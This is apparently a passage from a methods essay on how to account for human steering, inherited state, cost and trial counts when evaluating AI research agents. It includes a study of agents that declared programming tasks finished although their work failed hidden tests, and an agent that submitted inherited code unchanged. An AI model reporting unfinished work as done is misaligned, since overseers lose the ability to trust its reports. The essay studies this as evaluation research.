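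Wang and colleagues conclude that the need for steering did not shrink, since steering messages per 0.01 of improvement rose from 11.5 early on to 19.1 at the end. That ratio is hard to interpret because later gains were smaller, and messages per day fell from 7.8 in the first 11 days to 4.4 in the last 13. The agents also worked for as long as about 21 hours without a message, and in that stretch they made 259 evaluations and built an entry that set a new best the next day.

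All of this comes from one campaign, and nobody ran the same month without the researcher as a control. Wang and colleagues say that a campaign of this length can't be repeated as a controlled study. The agents might have discovered the problem with mse themselves a week later, when the system studied the grader's code. The log is good evidence of what the researcher did and when, but much weaker evidence of how the agents would have done alone.

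### What the $7,703 leaves out

Wang and colleagues put the cost of the campaign at $7,703, with $4,040 for 2,020 GPU hours at an assumed $2 each and $3,663 for language models. The language model cost consists of $3,338 for tokens at list price and $325 for monthly subscriptions. One $200 subscription covered 7.2 billion tokens of Claude Opus 5. Paying by the token would probably have cost far more, even though most of the tokens were cached.

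The breakdown omits the researcher's time, the work of the developers who wrote two major updates to the agents' system during the campaign, and GPU use in the opening days. The message log gives only a lower limit on the researcher's hours. Typing 2,997 words at 40 words a minute takes 75 minutes, but the researcher also read reports, decided what to say, and checked in at least once a day. The $7,703 therefore covers only machines and models, and the whole project cost more.

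### One-time fixes and oversight of each run

Some help teaches the system something it can use again. Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, divide the number of interventions H into two parts:

H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap counts one-time capability building, in which people turn technical corrections into reusable instructions. H_run counts the oversight that each run needs. Fei and colleagues' agents spent about two weeks simulating copper-zinc alloys, used as catalysts for making methanol, to learn which metal gathers at the surface. The agents made 13,679 tool calls and received 16 human interventions. Four were technical corrections, and the other twelve were the initial specification, two changes of goal, and nine approvals or decisions at critical points.

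Fei and colleagues claim that H_cap shrinks toward zero over later campaigns. If their four corrections never need repeating and no new ones arise, the average number of interventions over K similar campaigns is

12 + 4/K

This gives 16 for one campaign, 14 for two and 12.4 for ten. Even if the claim is right, the average can fall by only a quarter, because most of the help was oversight. If every later campaign needs *f* new corrections, the average approaches 12 + *f* instead, which is 14 when *f* is two.

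The claim remains untested because Fei and colleagues ran only one campaign. None of the four problems recurred in that campaign, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that clear rules last. But new problems can keep appearing. In the Virtual Cell campaign, only about 10 of 37 launches ran to their planned end, and failures such as storage breaking down under load appeared only during long use. Some corrections may also be of little use in other projects. For example, a limit on plausible energies for one alloy may be wrong for another, though a rule that protects other people's jobs on a shared machine applies to any project.

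The energy limit also shows how much a "technical" correction can affect the science. It excluded 8 of 25 comparisons as unreliable, and the paper's main finding, that most of the molecules tested drive zinc away from the surface, rests on the other 17. The approvals also varied widely. One was for accepting some calculations that had not fully converged. Another was for moving computing time to a control experiment that an auditing agent had called for, and the result overturned a central claim in the draft.

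The count of 16 starts with the run, so it excludes the work of experts whose knowledge went into the system's original skills. That work is part of the inherited state. Fei and colleagues' collaborators estimate that a senior researcher would need one to two months for the same project. Comparing that working time with the run's two calendar weeks doesn't show how many hours the agents saved.

### Fixed messages and full lists

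Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, avoided most of these problems by restricting what anyone could send to the agent doing the research. In five runs, an agent chose its own research question, carried out the study and wrote a paper. Once a run had started, the agent could receive only messages with fixed wording. Another agent sent these messages, 14 to resume work after an interruption and 5 to pass on a review by a third model. The logs contain no research advice from people and no requests for permission.

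This makes help during the runs nearly equal, but people had done their work beforehand. The agent started with about 7,300 words of instructions and 2,400 words on how to form a question. That is more than three times as many words as the Virtual Cell researcher typed to steer a whole month, though a model helped prepare the instructions. Fujimura revised them over 13 development runs. One revision added a sentence suggesting themes such as societal problems that open data could help solve. In the next run, 14 of 15 candidate questions were about such problems, compared with none in the run before. Other instructions changed at the same time, so the added sentence may not be the only cause.

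Even a fixed message can affect a run. In three of the five runs, the agent responded again to an old message telling it to resume, and gave itself up to 260 extra seconds.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let people intervene and listed every intervention. Their agent spent about ten weeks designing an image-recognition model and tested roughly a hundred ideas, one at a time. The list has only nine entries, and Safdar and Saadeldin call them all strategic because the agent still chose each experiment and wrote the code.

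The descriptions are more informative than the total. In one entry, people gave the agent access to research papers and permission to change code after a long period of little progress. The share of its ideas that involved code changes then rose from 5% to 76%, and its best accuracy on that benchmark rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. The access and permission came with new instructions, so the list can't show which of the three helped. In another entry, people gave the agent five example directions. It later tried versions of all five, and the larger of its next two improvements used a low-rank method, which was one of the suggested types. The written description shows that people supplied this idea, which the label "strategic" would have hidden.

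Fixed messages are better for comparing agents because every agent can receive the same ones. A full list of interventions is better for long projects where people will step in anyway. In both cases, the record should include the instructions written before the run and the number of trial runs used to improve them.

### Comparing an assisted agent with an unassisted one

If a person helped the higher-scoring of two agents, experimenters can make the comparison fairer by giving both agents the same help. This is simple with a fixed script, but advice that suits one agent may be useless to the other. For example, telling an agent that a metric is stuck at zero doesn't help if the agent has already moved it off zero. Experimenters can instead give each agent the same amount of an expert's time, say ten minutes a day, with the same rules about what the expert may say. The expert will learn from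 the first run, so different experts should help different agents, or the order in which an expert helps the agents should be random.

Another remedy is to run both agents with and without help. Suppose agent A scores 50 alone and 62 with help, while agent B scores 55 alone and 58 with help. B is the better choice for unattended work, and A is better for work with a person. Comparing only A's 62 with B's 55 would not show which agent is better in either setting. Each of the four conditions needs several runs because scores vary by chance.

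When whole runs are too expensive to repeat, researchers can test the effect of a single message. They save the run's state just before the message, then continue several copies with it and several without. In the Virtual Cell campaign, this could have shown within days whether the remark about mse made the difference, although the limit of two official submissions a day would have restricted how many copies the grader could score.

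The third possibility is to price the hours. If a run costs C dollars in models and machines and takes *t* hours of people's time at *w* dollars an hour, the total is

C + w·t

The report should show *w* and *t* separately so that readers can use their own rate. If an unassisted agent reaches a target for $500, and an assisted one reaches it for $300 plus three hours of help, the assisted agent is cheaper only when an hour of help costs less than about $67.

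If people spent two hours a day on the Virtual Cell campaign for 34 days, they would contribute 68 hours. At $100 an hour, that would add $6,800 and bring the total to $14,503. About 77 hours at this rate would cost as much as all the models and GPUs together. The developers' time would be an additional cost.

The price of human help may be very different from its value to the run. Someone who already knows the answer can reveal it in a minute, which costs less than two dollars at the same rate. If the comparison is meant to show what an agent can do alone, no hourly rate can correct for that hint, so the comparison needs a run without it.

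## Inherited state: the cost of making it and the cost of using it

Few research agents start from nothing. A run may begin with a program from another search or a harness tuned on similar tasks. The agent may also have notes, skills, the history of an earlier session or a copy of another agent's workspace. Human work can become inherited state too. In the MatHarness study, for example, people turned their one-time corrections into reusable instructions. The language model's weights are also inherited, though hardly anyone lists them.

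The production cost of inherited state is the resources that went into making it. Its cost of use is the resources a run uses once it has that state. A ledger that opens when the run starts records only the cost of use. If one search begins with a good program, another begins with only the problem statement, and both use 600,000 tokens, their ledgers show the same total.

### A harness that took eight days to make

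*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which one research agent rewrites the code of another. Each rewritten agent works through a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness engineering. If its average score on hidden data beats the best so far, the system keeps the rewrite and edits that version next. The run started from AIDE₀, a simplified version of the tree-search agent AIDE. Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The last one it kept, at step 85, is called AIDE₈₅.

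The researchers then tested the finished agent on four benchmarks that they had not used to choose it. They also tested their company's own agent, which people had developed over two years. WeatherBench 2 is a set of weather data, and the agent's task here is to improve a forecasting program.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (points) | MLE-Bench (percentile) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in skill) | FML-bench (improvement) |
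|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 | 67.8 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 | 72.2 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Human-built agent | 1511 | 70.8 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

Every agent had the same allowance per run: $5 on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench, $15 on the weather task, and 100 steps on FML-bench. These equal allowances support the claim that AIDE₈₅ makes better use of a fixed budget than AIDE₀. One reason is that AIDE₀ puts its whole history into its prompts, while AIDE₈₅ reads a short summary. By the end of an ALE-Bench run, AIDE₈₅'s prompts were about 50 times shorter.

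The caps leave out the eight days during which the system ran each working candidate several times on every task. Those runs cost far more than proposing the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues describe further runs of the loop as prohibitively costly, so production must have been very expensive compared with a $5 run.

The comparison also omits the two years of human work that went into the human-built agent. The table includes neither the developers' salaries nor AIDE₈₅'s computing bill, which are different kinds of production cost. Because the human-built agent proposed the rewrites, a full account of AIDE₈₅'s production cost would include some share of those two years of work.

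### Searches that start from another agent's program

A starting program for the benchmark problem itself is a more direct kind of help. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests, ten of which make up its Lite version, and its developers built a search agent for it, ALE-Agent. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) started its own search on each of these ten contests from the best program ALE-Agent had found. The search improved the scores by about 2.3% on average, mostly by changing details while leaving the original algorithm recognizable.

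In one contest, AHC039, ALE-Agent's program scored high enough for fifth place, and ShinkaEvolve's improved version of it would have come second. That result belongs to both systems, so a reader who credits it to ShinkaEvolve alone will greatly overrate its search.

Xu and colleagues report that EvoX also started from ALE-Agent's programs in its ALE-Bench runs. Liu and colleagues say EvoX starts from a simple random-sampling strategy, but that refers to its rules for choosing which programs to build on, not to the source of its first program.

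*Organon* (2026), which introduces a newer search system, includes the starting point in its results for ALE-Bench Lite, listing ALE-Agent as an "initialization reference" beside OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and Organon itself. Organon averaged 2,478.6 points, 32.2% more than ALE-Agent and 20.5% more than EvoX. These percentages imply averages of about 1,875 for ALE-Agent and 2,057 for EvoX, so EvoX had roughly nine-tenths of its points before its search began. On a contest about a sliding tree puzzle, EvoX and ALE-Agent both scored 1652.0, so EvoX's search seems to have added nothing there.

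The starting programs took a lot of computation to produce. *ALE-Bench* (2025) reports that running three versions of ALE-Agent on the ten contests occupied three large cloud machines for about half a day, not including the cost of the model calls. Xu and colleagues put ALE-Agent's search at about a thousand generations per problem. Gideoni and colleagues, largely following ShinkaEvolve's set-up, gave each method 50 programs per problem. If a generation produces one program, the search for the starting program was about twenty times as long as the search under test.

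Methods that share a starting program can still be compared fairly, because the resources used to make it are the same for each method and cancel out. This was the case in Gideoni and colleagues' test, where independent sampling and their other simple method each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems, measured on the public cases. The resources don't cancel out when one search is given a starting program and another has to write its own. In Xu and colleagues' token counts, writing one took nearly half of ShinkaEvolve's tokens on one problem.

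### When inherited state repays its cost

Let P be the production cost of some inherited state, *c* the cost of a task from scratch, and *u* the cost of the same task with the state. For K tasks, starting from scratch each time costs cK and using the state costs P + uK. The two are equal at

K = P/(c − u)

Suppose a library of skills took 6 million tokens to build and reduces the tokens needed for each task from 2 million to 0.75 million. Each task then saves 1.25 million tokens. Since 6/1.25 = 4.8, the total savings exceed the tokens used to build the library on the fifth task. Amounts in the table are in millions of tokens.

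| Tasks | Total from scratch | Total with the library | Full cost per task with the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 9.00 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 9.75 | 1.95 |
| 20 | 40.00 | 21.00 | 1.05 |

The formula assumes that the results are equally good with and without the state. If they aren't, *c* should be the cost of the cheapest known way to reach the same quality without it. Srikanth and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. AIDE₈₅ scored 1,790 on ALE-Bench with the inexpensive model Gemini 3 Flash and $5 per run. AIDE₀ scored 1,796 with the much stronger Claude Fable 5 and $20 per run. Of these two options, AIDE₈₅ is $15 cheaper per run. If the eight-day run had cost $10,000, a figure assumed only for illustration, the savings would cover that after 667 runs. It would take longer if AIDE₀ could reach the same score for less than $20 with another model.

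Failed attempts belong in P. The 92 rewrites that AIDE² rejected were part of the search that found the other seven, so counting only those seven would understate P. The same applies to whole production runs. AIDE² had two further complete runs, which kept only two and four rewrites. When a laboratory makes three libraries and publishes the best, P is the total for all three. In the example, that would be 18 million tokens, and the library would break even on the fifteenth task instead of the fifth. If each attempt uses an amount A and produces something usable with probability *q*, the average P is A/q.

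Inherited state also needs upkeep, since notes go out of date and a tuned harness may need changes when a new model arrives. If upkeep adds *m* per task, the break-even point becomes P/(c − u − m). With upkeep of 0.35 million tokens per task, the library in the example breaks even on the seventh task. It never breaks even if upkeep is 1.25 million or more, or if a better model makes the library useless after four tasks.

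Sharing the library spreads the tokens used to build it over more tasks. If ten laboratories each use it for two tasks, each of the twenty tasks takes 1.05 million tokens, including its share of the building, although no single laboratory would have saved enough tokens to make up for building the library alone. This average depends on how many people will use the library, which nobody knows at publication. It is therefore better for a paper to report P and *u* separately than to give a single average per task, because readers can then put in their own number of tasks.

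The two figures are also useful for different decisions. Someone deciding whether to download a finished library needs to know the cost of using it, while the full cost matters to anyone who would have to build a similar one for a different field or who is judging whether the method that made it is efficient. When researchers don't know the production cost in tokens or dollars, they can still report the number of days, machines and attempts.

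### Whether a published tool is a sunk cost

The cost of building a tool that anyone can download is sunk, so a run that uses the tool arguably shouldn't be charged for it. Researchers already treat pretraining this way. Pretraining a large language model costs far more than tuning a harness, but they don't include a share of it in the cost of a night of experiments.

This argument is correct for a user choosing among finished tools, but it works less well for comparing research methods. When two agents run on the same model, they share the same pretraining, so it can be left out of the comparison, but a harness that only one of them has cannot. If the agents run on different models, pretraining is part of the difference between them, and the comparison is between whole systems rather than search methods.

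How closely the earlier work resembles the task also matters. A pretrained model has so many uses that one run's share of the resources used to make it is tiny. A harness tuned on machine-learning tasks can be used for many such tasks. A starting program for one contest helps only with that contest, so the resources used to make it can't be divided among other tasks. Making it is best treated as the first part of the same search, and the run's total should include those resources.

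The production cost also matters for claims about self-improvement. Srikanth and colleagues propose self-improving agents such as AIDE² as a way to counter the diminishing returns on research spending. Whether such a loop does so depends on how much research its own budget would have bought if spent in the ordinary way, which can't be determined from a $5 cap on the finished agent.

### Carrying work from one task to the next

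Continual AutoResearch is the most thorough recent test of inherited state. Qin and colleagues gave two copies of each of five agents the same tasks in the same order. The persistent copy kept its history and files between tasks, while the reset copy started each task without them. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and Kimi K3 in OpenCode.

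The nine task families each contain three to five tasks, usually with 30 minutes per task. In three families the agent classifies synthetic data with a shared hidden structure, in one it looks for equations that become simpler after a change of variables, in three it forecasts electricity or traffic, and in two it works with ordinary tables of data. Well-known datasets have neutral names so that an agent can't recognize them and recall a good method. The agent has nothing to inherit on the first task in each family, so the results cover the other 32 tasks.

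Qin and colleagues converted all scores to a common scale of 0 to 100 and measured the average height of the best-so-far curve over the time budget. The table shows how much higher the persistent copies scored on that average and on the result they finally chose. The fourth column compares the curves again after cutting both copies to the same number of valid candidates.

| Agent | Minutes to first valid result, persistent / reset | Gain in average height | Gain with equal candidates | Gain in final result |
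|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.5 / 18.7 | +21.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 / 16.3 | +20.9 | +6.5 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | 7.7 / 11.1 | +7.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 / 8.5 | +6.1 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4 / 9.2 | +3.0 | +1.2 | +0.2 |

The persistent copies had the higher average for all five agents, mainly because they had something to submit sooner. The curve stays at zero until the first valid result, so a result worth *r* points that arrives *d* minutes sooner adds r × d/30 to the average. The reset copy of Kimi finished with about 73 points, and the persistent copy got its first valid result 9.2 minutes sooner. That adds 73 × 9.2/30, or about 22 points, which is about all of Kimi's measured gain.

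The control with equal numbers of candidates fits this explanation, because the gain falls to between −0.5 and +1.7 points for every agent except Sonnet. Four of the five persistent copies produced fewer candidates, so their gains did not come from trying more. When Qin and colleagues started each curve at the first valid result and subtracted that result's score, no agent kept an advantage. The inherited work helped the agents get started, and helped Sonnet start with a better solution, but there is no sign that it made them better at improving a solution afterwards.

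The lead therefore shrinks with time. Averaged over the five agents, the best result of the persistent copies was ahead by 24.0 points after a quarter of the budget, 15.7 after half, 6.5 after three-quarters and 1.2 at the deadline. By then, only the persistent copies of Kimi and Sonnet were still ahead.

Most of these figures come from a single pair of runs. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its gain in average height varied by up to 7.14 points. That variation is small compared with the gains of Kimi and Sonnet, but larger than those of the two GPT models and nearly as large as that of Opus. The evidence for those three agents is therefore weak, although Qin and colleagues call the variation small relative to the overall effects.

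Separate runs with limits of 15, 30 and 60 minutes on one of the synthetic families, again with GPT-5.6 Sol, support the same conclusion. As the limit rose, the persistent copy's advantage in the final result and in the average height of the curve shrank, because the reset copy had time to catch up. Its advantage in the quality of the first result grew, possibly because longer earlier tasks had given it more to learn from. If so, the better start had also taken more time to produce.

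### The earlier tasks in the account

Both runs in each pair get the same time for the current task, but that budget leaves out the earlier tasks that built the state. By the fifth task in a family, the persistent copy has already done two hours of relevant work. If only the fifth task needed solving, the persistent copy's full time is two and a half hours. A reset copy given two and a half hours for that task might well do better, since the gap had nearly closed after 30 minutes.

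If somebody wanted all five tasks solved, both copies spend the same two and a half hours in total, and the inherited state is a by-product of that necessary work. The only resources to count toward producing it are the extra ones used to keep it. Clock time doesn't capture all of these, because a session that carries its history forward may read many more tokens in the same 30 minutes.

The break-even formula also works for the time to a first valid result. Suppose someone runs one 30-minute task only to build up experience. At the average savings in the table, Kimi would make up the 30 minutes by the fourth later task. GPT-5.4, which saves only 0.8 minutes per task, would need 38 later tasks.

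More preparation does not always help. Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same weather-forecasting task after two, four or six earlier tasks. Compared with a fresh start, its first result was better by 3.6, 5.5 and 5.3 points respectively, but its final result was slightly worse each time. After six tasks, the average height of its curve was also 31 points lower. Each length was tested only once, but the last two tasks took another hour and had no visible benefit.

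### Related notes, unrelated notes and no notes

A persistent session keeps code, files and conversation, so researchers can't tell from its gains which of them helped. Qin and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on five energy-forecasting tasks, each started in a new session. An agent could inherit only the cards on which it had recorded claims, evidence and advice after earlier experiments. One condition supplied cards from earlier tasks in the same family, one supplied cards from unrelated tasks, and one supplied none.

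The first three columns of figures show the advantage of related cards over unrelated ones, and the last shows their advantage over no cards.

| Agent | First result | Average height | Final result | Final result, compared with no cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | +2.6 | −15.5 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +3.9 | −27.3 | −3.2 | +0.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −2.9 | +25.6 | −0.2 | +14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.9 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +5.0 |

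Unrelated cards raised the agents' final results about as much as related cards did. Sonnet gained 14.9 points with unrelated cards and 14.7 with related ones, and GPT-5.4 gained 4.8 and 5.0. The relevant knowledge therefore explains almost none of the final gain, but a study without the unrelated cards would have credited Sonnet's gain to what the agent had learned. Perhaps reading any careful notes makes these agents work more carefully, or perhaps the runs without cards were unlucky. The averages cover only four tasks.

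In the logs, related notes sometimes helped agents and sometimes misled them. On a solar-power task, earlier notes suggested modelling a repeating daily pattern and then correcting the remainder. GPT kept the idea but worked out the right period for the new data. Its first forecast had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for an agent with unrelated notes. By the end, their errors were closer, at 0.41 and 0.48.

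On another task, Sonnet had 21 cards that closely matched the data and named a best-known type of model. It produced a valid forecast of that type after 9.2 minutes, while the copy with unrelated cards took 21.4 minutes. But the slower copy had looked at more kinds of model, and its final error was lower (0.543 versus 0.588). With no cards, the error was 0.538.

Advice can also be right in general but too strong. Opus 5 once missed a deadline without submitting anything, and wrote itself a rule to submit something valid within about three minutes. On the next task, it trained a quick model on a subset of the data and made only two valid attempts. The reset copy made eight and scored 0.998, compared with 0.978 for the copy with the rule, on a measure where 1 is perfect. A shared machine was also under heavy load at the time, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

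### Inheritance paid for within the run

An experiment can account for the resources used to make inherited state by making that state within its own budget. In *AGENTGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026), each run launches new agents, three at a time, for up to 20 rounds. A new agent usually gets a copy of one or two earlier agents' workspaces, with their code, notes and recorded attempts, and decides what to use. If its best program beats the current best in its line, the new program replaces the old one. Every parent workspace comes from the same run, so the run's total already includes the resources used to make it.

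The tasks were 16 past competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and the score was the average percentage of human teams that the agent's submission beat. A single agent working in one long session scored 61.20%, and the full system scored 71.13%. To find out how much of the difference came from inheritance, Tan and colleagues ran a control in which every agent started from scratch. The control scored 65.76% under the same stopping rule and 67.25% when it ran all 20 rounds.

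Nearly half of the improvement over the single agent therefore came from restarting and keeping the best result, with nothing inherited. Part of the reason is that 14 of the 16 single agents stopped early, after a median of about 22 of the 180 attempts they were allowed per competition. The remaining 5.37 points, from 65.76% to 71.13%, are the estimated effect of inheritance under the same stopping rule. The 95% interval runs from −0.80 to 12.29, so the true effect could be zero.

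The control is a better test of inheritance than another of the study's comparisons, which makes inheritance look much more powerful. In that comparison, agents with a parent's workspace beat the current best program in 70.7% of contests, while agents that started from scratch did so in 17.8%. But as Tan and colleagues point out, an agent that starts with the program it has to beat needs only one small improvement.

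The full system used 5.39 billion tokens over the 16 competitions and cost about $155. The control with all 20 rounds used 3.48 billion tokens and cost about $74, even though it scored more experiments (4,007 compared with 3,286). On average, a scored experiment cost about two and a half times as much with inheritance. One likely reason is the extra reading, as agents made a median of 25 tool calls to look through inherited files. They also reran the parent's best configuration before trying anything new.

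It is unclear what the control would have scored with another $81. From the second round on, its best program improved in 15.5% of rounds, compared with 75.0% for the full system, so more restarts would probably have raised its score only slowly. Money alone may not explain the gap, but the experiment doesn't compare the two at equal cost.

### A directory of skills

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, measured both costs together over hundreds of tasks. The tasks were office work, such as creating records or changing settings in business software, rather than research. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent commands directly to the software's programming interface. One version could save useful procedures in a skills directory and read them later, while the other started each task afresh.

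| Software | Tasks | Cost per task without skills | Cost per task with skills | Change in success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 330 | $0.78 | $0.44 | +3.4 |
| ERPNext | 207 | $0.46 | $0.35 | +5.3 |
| GitLab | 192 | $0.28 | $0.31 | +1.6 |

The averages with skills include the tokens the agent used to write and maintain the directory, so they are full costs. The directory saved about $112 over the 330 tasks on ServiceNow but added about $6 on GitLab, where using the skills costs more than working from scratch. The break-even formula therefore has no positive answer for GitLab, however little the skills cost to make. The higher success rate doesn't offset the extra cost. At the agent's usual success rate on GitLab, each completed task costs about 37 cents without skills and 40 cents with them.

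The difference probably depends on what the model already knows. The agent wrote only two skill files for GitLab, whose interface is well documented and widely used. It wrote 11 for ServiceNow and 25 for ERPNext, and most of their content was things the agent had learned by trial and error, such as which internal field name matches a label on the screen, rather than the procedure itself. On those two platforms the directory grew quickly during the first third of the tasks and then levelled off. Upkeep was light because the agent usually checked the directory in one or two calls and added to it only when it had learned something new.

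Bechard and colleagues ran each set of tasks once, in one fixed order. A skill learned on the third task can help with hundreds more tasks than the same skill learned near the end, so a different order could change the savings considerably.

### Inherited work that does harm

The skills in that study had worked at least once before the agent relied on them, but inherited work can also be wrong. To measure the effect of wrong work, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a programming task finished although its work failed the hidden tests. They gave that work to another agent, along with the original request but no warning that anything was wrong. The same agent also attempted each task from a clean start. The tasks came from the benchmarks DeepSWE, where agents change code repositories, and Terminal-Bench, where they work on a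 whole machine.

All five agents did worse with the inherited work. The success rate fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench. The inherited work on DeepSWE was usually close to correct, with the median case passing 98.4% of the hidden tests. The table shows the DeepSWE results, including the typical number of steps as a proportion of the number taken from a clean start.

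| Agent | Success from a clean start | Success with inherited work | Relative number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 1.02 |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 0.84 |

GLM beats Qwen by 17.8 points from a clean start but loses to it by 15.2 with inherited work, so their ranking depends on the starting state. Giving every agent the same inherited files would give them the same starting point, but the comparison would partly measure how well each agent checks someone else's work.

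Most of the agents also used fewer steps when they started from inherited work, so counting only those steps would make the inherited work appear to save effort. GLM took a little over half as many steps as from a clean start but solved less than a quarter as many tasks, so it used roughly two and a half times as many steps per solved task. These figures exclude the work of producing the inherited state, which typically took the earlier agent 134 steps and 48 minutes.

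Li and colleagues attribute the failures to what they call acceptance bias, a tendency to treat the existing work as the definition of what remains to be done. In 59 to 88% of failed DeepSWE runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. The same agents passed most of those tests when they started clean. Every agent looked at the inherited changes and could have discarded them and started over, but none did. In one run, Gemini read the earlier code, ran the tests that came with it, saw them pass, and submitted it without changing a file. Gemini had passed all 11 of the missing hidden tests when it started clean.

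These cases overstate the average danger, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose work that had failed, whereas AIDE² and AGENTGA pass on only work that has already scored well. But ShinkaEvolve tended to stay close to ALE-Agent's algorithm, which suggests that even a good starting program can narrow a search. Li and colleagues also compared runs that kept more of the earlier work with runs that kept less, for three of the five agents, and the runs that kept more had success rates 14 to 23 points lower. Researchers can check whether inherited state is holding an agent back by also running the same agent from a clean start with the same budget.

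## Candidates and backtests: why search is reported apart from model spending

Tokens, machine time, human help and inherited state measure the resources used to produce a result. The trial count, or number of candidates scored, indicates how far to discount the best score for luck. It can't be inferred from model spending, or model spending from it. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on 1,000 days of random prices. The best version had a Sharpe ratio, the usual measure of return for risk, of 1.27, although random prices contain nothing to predict. The search used no language model, so its token count would be zero. In *Quant-Arena*, by contrast, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) allow expensive models such as Claude Opus 5.5 to score only five strategies per run.

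Searches with the same number of trials can also cost very different amounts. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, paid about $1.80 for a search of 100 candidates with GPT-4.1 and about $6.80 with Claude Sonnet 5. Each search had 100 chances to produce a good result by luck, so the higher cost doesn't justify discounting the result less.

### The Sharpe ratio and its error

A backtest is a trial of a trading strategy on past market data. From the returns, researchers calculate the annual Sharpe ratio

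SR = (μ/σ)√q

where μ is the mean return above that of a risk-free asset, σ is the standard deviation of those returns, and *q* is the number of returns per year. A strategy that earns 0.05% a day above the risk-free rate, with a daily standard deviation of 1% and 252 trading days a year, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.05 × √252 = 0.79.

A backtest only estimates the true ratio. Suppose a strategy has no edge, meaning its true ratio is zero, and its returns are roughly normal and independent. Estimates from *y* years of data then vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y, which is 1 for one year and 0.45 for five. Using hourly instead of daily prices doesn't reduce this error, because it depends on the number of years, not the number of returns.

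### The best of many strategies with no edge

Suppose *N* independent strategies have no edge, and we score each by its estimated Sharpe ratio, measured in standard deviations. Each score is then a draw from the standard normal distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is Φ. The chance that all *N* scores fall below *x* is Φ(x)ᴺ. For large *N*, this is close to exp(−N(1 − Φ(x))), where N(1 − Φ(x)) is the expected number of scores above *x*.

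Let *a* be the level that one score exceeds on average, and *b* the level that 1/e scores exceed on average, with e ≈ 2.718:

a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

b = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Around these levels, the average number of scores above *x* shrinks almost exponentially, by a factor of e for each step of b − a. It is therefore about exp(−(x − a)/(b − a)). Putting this into the earlier expression gives exp(−exp(−(x − a)/(b − a))) as the chance that the best score is below *x*. This is a Gumbel distribution, and its mean is a + γ(b − a), where γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The expected best score is therefore about

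K(N) = (1 − γ)a + γb

For 100 trials, *a* is 2.33 and *b* is 2.68, so K is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. The table gives other values of K and the corresponding annual Sharpe ratios in a five-year backtest. The last column shows how many years of data are needed to bring the expected best Sharpe ratio down to 1.

| Trials | Expected best, in standard deviations | Expected best Sharpe ratio over five years | Years of data for an expected best of 1 |
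|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.19 | 0.53 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

The discount grows quickly at first and then slowly, so going from 5 trials to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 10,000. Undercounting a large search by half does little harm, since reporting 5,000 trials instead of 10,000 would lower the expected best by only 0.17. But reporting 5 trials instead of 100 would cut the discount by more than half.

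### Deflating a search of 102 trials

The Deflated Sharpe Ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, turns this expected best into a test. Its threshold uses the spread that the search's own scores showed:

SR₀ = √V · K(N)

Here *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios of all the trials. The test then compares the winner's ratio with the threshold:

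DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃·SR + (g₄ − 1)·SR²/4) )

*T* is the number of returns, g₃ is their skewness and g₄ is their kurtosis. Both Sharpe ratios are per period, not per year. The square root in the denominator allows for returns that aren't normally distributed. Occasional large losses increase the denominator and bring the result closer to one half. A strategy passes if its result is at least 0.95, meaning that a strategy whose true ratio equaled the threshold would have a lower measured ratio at least 95% of the time.

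*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) applied the test to an agent running GPT-4.1. The agent composed 100 strategies for trading 453 large US stocks and saw only their 2017–2021 results. A ledger recorded all 102 strategies evaluated, including the reference strategies. The best, a contrarian strategy based on recent price moves and trading volume, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks.

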